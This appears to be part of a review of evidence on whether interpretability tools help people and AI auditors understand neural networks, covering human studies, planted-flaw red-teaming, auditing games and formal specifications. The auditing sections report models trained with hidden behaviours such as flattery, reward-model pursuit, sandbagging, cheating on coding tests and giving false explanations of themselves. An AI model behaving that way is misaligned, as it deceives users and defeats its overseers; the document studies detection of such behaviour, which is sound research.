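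People did fairly well without a guide because the important part of a photograph is often easy to guess. Always choosing the copy with less of the main object covered gave the right answer 63% of the time, as did choosing the copy where the square hid the plainest area. Neither rule uses any information about the filter, yet people with a guide were right only about four percentage points more often. The two researchers who had designed the task beat the online participants by only one to six points. The task may have been hard partly because the squares had a fixed size and couldn't cover exactly the part responsible. Still, people who had seen what activates a filter most were not much better at identifying that part than people who hadn't.

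In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, the same group (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) returned to the easier task on a much larger scale, collecting answers from more than 1,900 people about 767 filters and other units in nine networks. With photographs as a guide, people were right about 80% of the time. No network was clearly easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest, and the newest designs did slightly worse.

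They then made the task a little harder for two of the networks by taking the test photographs from slightly inside the ends of the activation range, at the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply when people had photographs as a guide, and almost to chance when they had synthetic images. The filters were probably still responding to the same things at these levels, because their activations tapered off smoothly. People had learned to recognise what activates a filter most, but this helped them much less with slightly weaker activations.

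### Finding a planted flaw

None of these participants had to predict what a whole network would do. A more practical test is to plant a flaw in a network and see if people can find it. Researchers then know the right answer, which they wouldn't with a natural flaw.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to make twelve kinds of mistake. For example, it tended to label pictures containing a fork as cicadas, and pictures with a smiley-face sticker as bullfrogs. They used nine methods to produce images that might reveal what triggers each mistake. A thousand people then tried to pick each trigger from eight options. A different group of 100 saw each method's images, and another 100 people saw the images from all nine.

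Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Several methods did much better, but none averaged above 50%. The most successful ones searched for patches that make the network mislabel a picture when pasted into it. Showing images from all the methods together worked slightly better still, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Casper and colleagues also compared synthetic images made for inner neurons with images made for the output neuron. To choose the inner neurons, they doubled the activation of each neuron in the layer before the output and picked the ten that most raised the score for the wrong label. The images for these ten neurons helped people less than the images for the output neuron. They suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and that each neuron also responds to things unrelated to the trigger.

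This is a rare direct comparison, and it is evidence against studying inner neurons one at a time. But it covers only twelve flaws and one way of choosing neurons. The study also had no group limited to trying pictures on the network and looking at the labels, so it can't show how much access to the inside helped overall.

Auditing games come closer to that comparison. In these games, teams try to find a language model's hidden objective or behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two from 2025. In the first, run by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found that the model was secretly pursuing high scores from the system used to train it. In the second, run by Taylor and colleagues, studying behaviour alone wasn't enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests. The first game had too few teams to show how much any particular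 tool contributed, and people can't replay a game once they know the answer.

### AI agents as auditors

The studies from 2026 mostly use AI agents instead of people, because an agent can repeat the task as often as researchers like. These studies show whether information about components helps an AI investigator, which is only indirect evidence about human understanding.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

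The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It had another AI write many texts for the model to continue, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed the model's activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had only mild training against confessing. These tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and made the agent slightly worse on models with stronger training against confessing.

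One model was sceptical of AI regulation but not of other kinds. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs by conversation alone, and in eight when it could also see sparse autoencoder features, some of which concerned AI governance. However, two tools that used only the model's behaviour led to success in 15 of 16 runs. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers. Its features pointed to programming competitions, which was a good clue, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour.

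Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested prediction instead of detection. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by applying a hidden rule to ten facts. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. In some conditions it also had the results of one tool for studying the model's internals. These are the results for models that hadn't learned to explain their decisions:

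| What the agent had | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% |
| Decisions and a traced circuit | 73.3% |
| Decisions and sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% |
| Decisions and gradients | 77.9% |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7% |

Gradients and relevance patching estimate how much each of the ten facts affects the decision. They use the network's internals, but they give the agent scores for parts of the input, not descriptions of components. The other tools mostly reflected which facts were in the input, whether or not the model used them. For example, an agent could tell from the features that a car was red without learning whether the colour affected the decision.

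When the models had learned to explain their rules honestly, an agent that read the explanations was right 81.8% of the time, slightly more often than with any internal tool. Its accuracy fell to 73.1% when the models had learned to give a false explanation, which is worse than with no explanation. Internal tools are therefore most useful when a model's own explanations are unreliable, though even then they improved accuracy by less than five percentage points.

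These results may partly depend on how researchers plant a flaw. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training a model for one narrow behaviour can damage its other abilities. They retrained 80 of the models from *Pando* with a gentler method and applied nine tools to both versions. One of these, the logit lens, which translates the activations in a middle layer directly into words, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. A tool that fails on a damaged model might therefore do better on an undamaged one.

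Planted flaws can also make internal tools look better than they are. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, avoided this problem by studying odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a program containing the function randomNum(max, min) and gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is actually 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b". The misleading names evidently caused most of the errors.

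The researchers collected many such cases and asked an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Making such predictions is very close to understanding as defined at the start. The agent always had the original conversation. In some conditions it could also use sparse autoencoder features, or one of two tools that describe activations in ordinary language.

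None of the three tools improved the agent's predictions for either of the two models tested. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night trying to find better ways to use the tools. The tools sometimes helped, but about as often they left out what mattered or misled the agent. Their output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never mentioned that the feature caused the behaviour. One tool's output included an explicit statement of this for only 0.6% of the changes that affected behaviour.

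Karvonen and colleagues think similar tools did well in auditing games because a planted behaviour often activates a concept in the model that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor only has to notice something out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, where the agent can already see it. Their study doesn't cover ablation or patching. They limited the tools to reading activations because an agent that could intervene might run the experiment it was supposed to predict.

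### Reading a formal specification

Even a valid proof is useful to people only if they understand the property it proves. Engineers often write the properties of changing systems, such as robots, in temporal logic, which has operators like "always" and "eventually". "Eventually always red" means that a light at some point turns red and stays red, but "always eventually red" means only that the light will always be red again at some point, so it also holds for a light that flashes red forever. Someone who confused the two could read a correct proof about a flashing light and expect the light to stay red.

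Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying such mistakes after two of them attended a research talk on robot planning where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed an error in the speaker's introduction to temporal logic. They surveyed 158 students, in three groups, and 29 researchers who had used the logic before. Participants translated between formulas and English in both directions, and judged whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula.

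Students and researchers made similar errors. They made the most errors when writing a formula from an English sentence, which is how a person tells a verifier what to prove. If the formula is wrong, even a verifier that works correctly will check the wrong property.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people could tell what a specification allows. They showed 62 participants a simple game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification of how the blue team must move. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game for blue, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could meet the specification. Each participant judged 30 cases.

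Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Guessing among three answers would give 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about ones that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Wrongly answering "valid" is the worse kind of mistake for safety, because the reader overlooks the failures that the specification was meant to exclude.

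Some of the specifications used English words in place of symbols, and others used a tree diagram. Participants preferred the English, but neither format significantly changed their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols weren't the main obstacle. People familiar with formal methods did better, although their scores still varied a lot.

Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that described temporal logic as interpretable, transparent or explainable to people. None had tested this on anyone but their own authors.

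The properties verified in neural networks are often simpler than these. Local robustness, for example, involves no sequence of events, so people may misread it less often, but they can still take it to mean that the label is correct. These experiments show that people can misunderstand a specification even when they can read every symbol in it.

### Confidence and accuracy

Good information should make people more confident when they are right and less confident when they are wrong. In the capture-the-flag study, the 13 participants most familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about equally so whether their answers were right or wrong. The other participants were slightly less confident in their wrong answers, but the difference was too small to be useful. The study compared people with different backgrounds, so it doesn't show that explanations make people overconfident.

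Borowski and colleagues found that people guided by photographs were right more often than people guided by synthetic images, and more confident in their correct answers. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the photographs also made people more confident in their mistakes.

Some explanations make predictions worse. In another part of their study, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, then gave these explanations to AI predictors. Weak predictors improved, but strong ones did worse because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Human readers might well react the same way, but the study didn't include any.

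Few experiments measure how component tests affect people's understanding of a network. Most of the human studies compare ways of presenting what activates a unit. For example, *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) used a version of the covered-picture task with 191 people to compare methods of making synthetic images. None of the human studies described here tested whether people who saw a circuit, or the results of an ablation or patching experiment, could predict the network's behaviour better than people who saw only its inputs and outputs.

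The newest studies of AI auditors don't always make this comparison either. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), GPT-6 Astra looked for planted flaws in medical prediction models by trying inputs. The researchers also let it see the weights of two neural networks, but neither had a planted flaw, so this part of the study can't show whether seeing the weights helps to find one.
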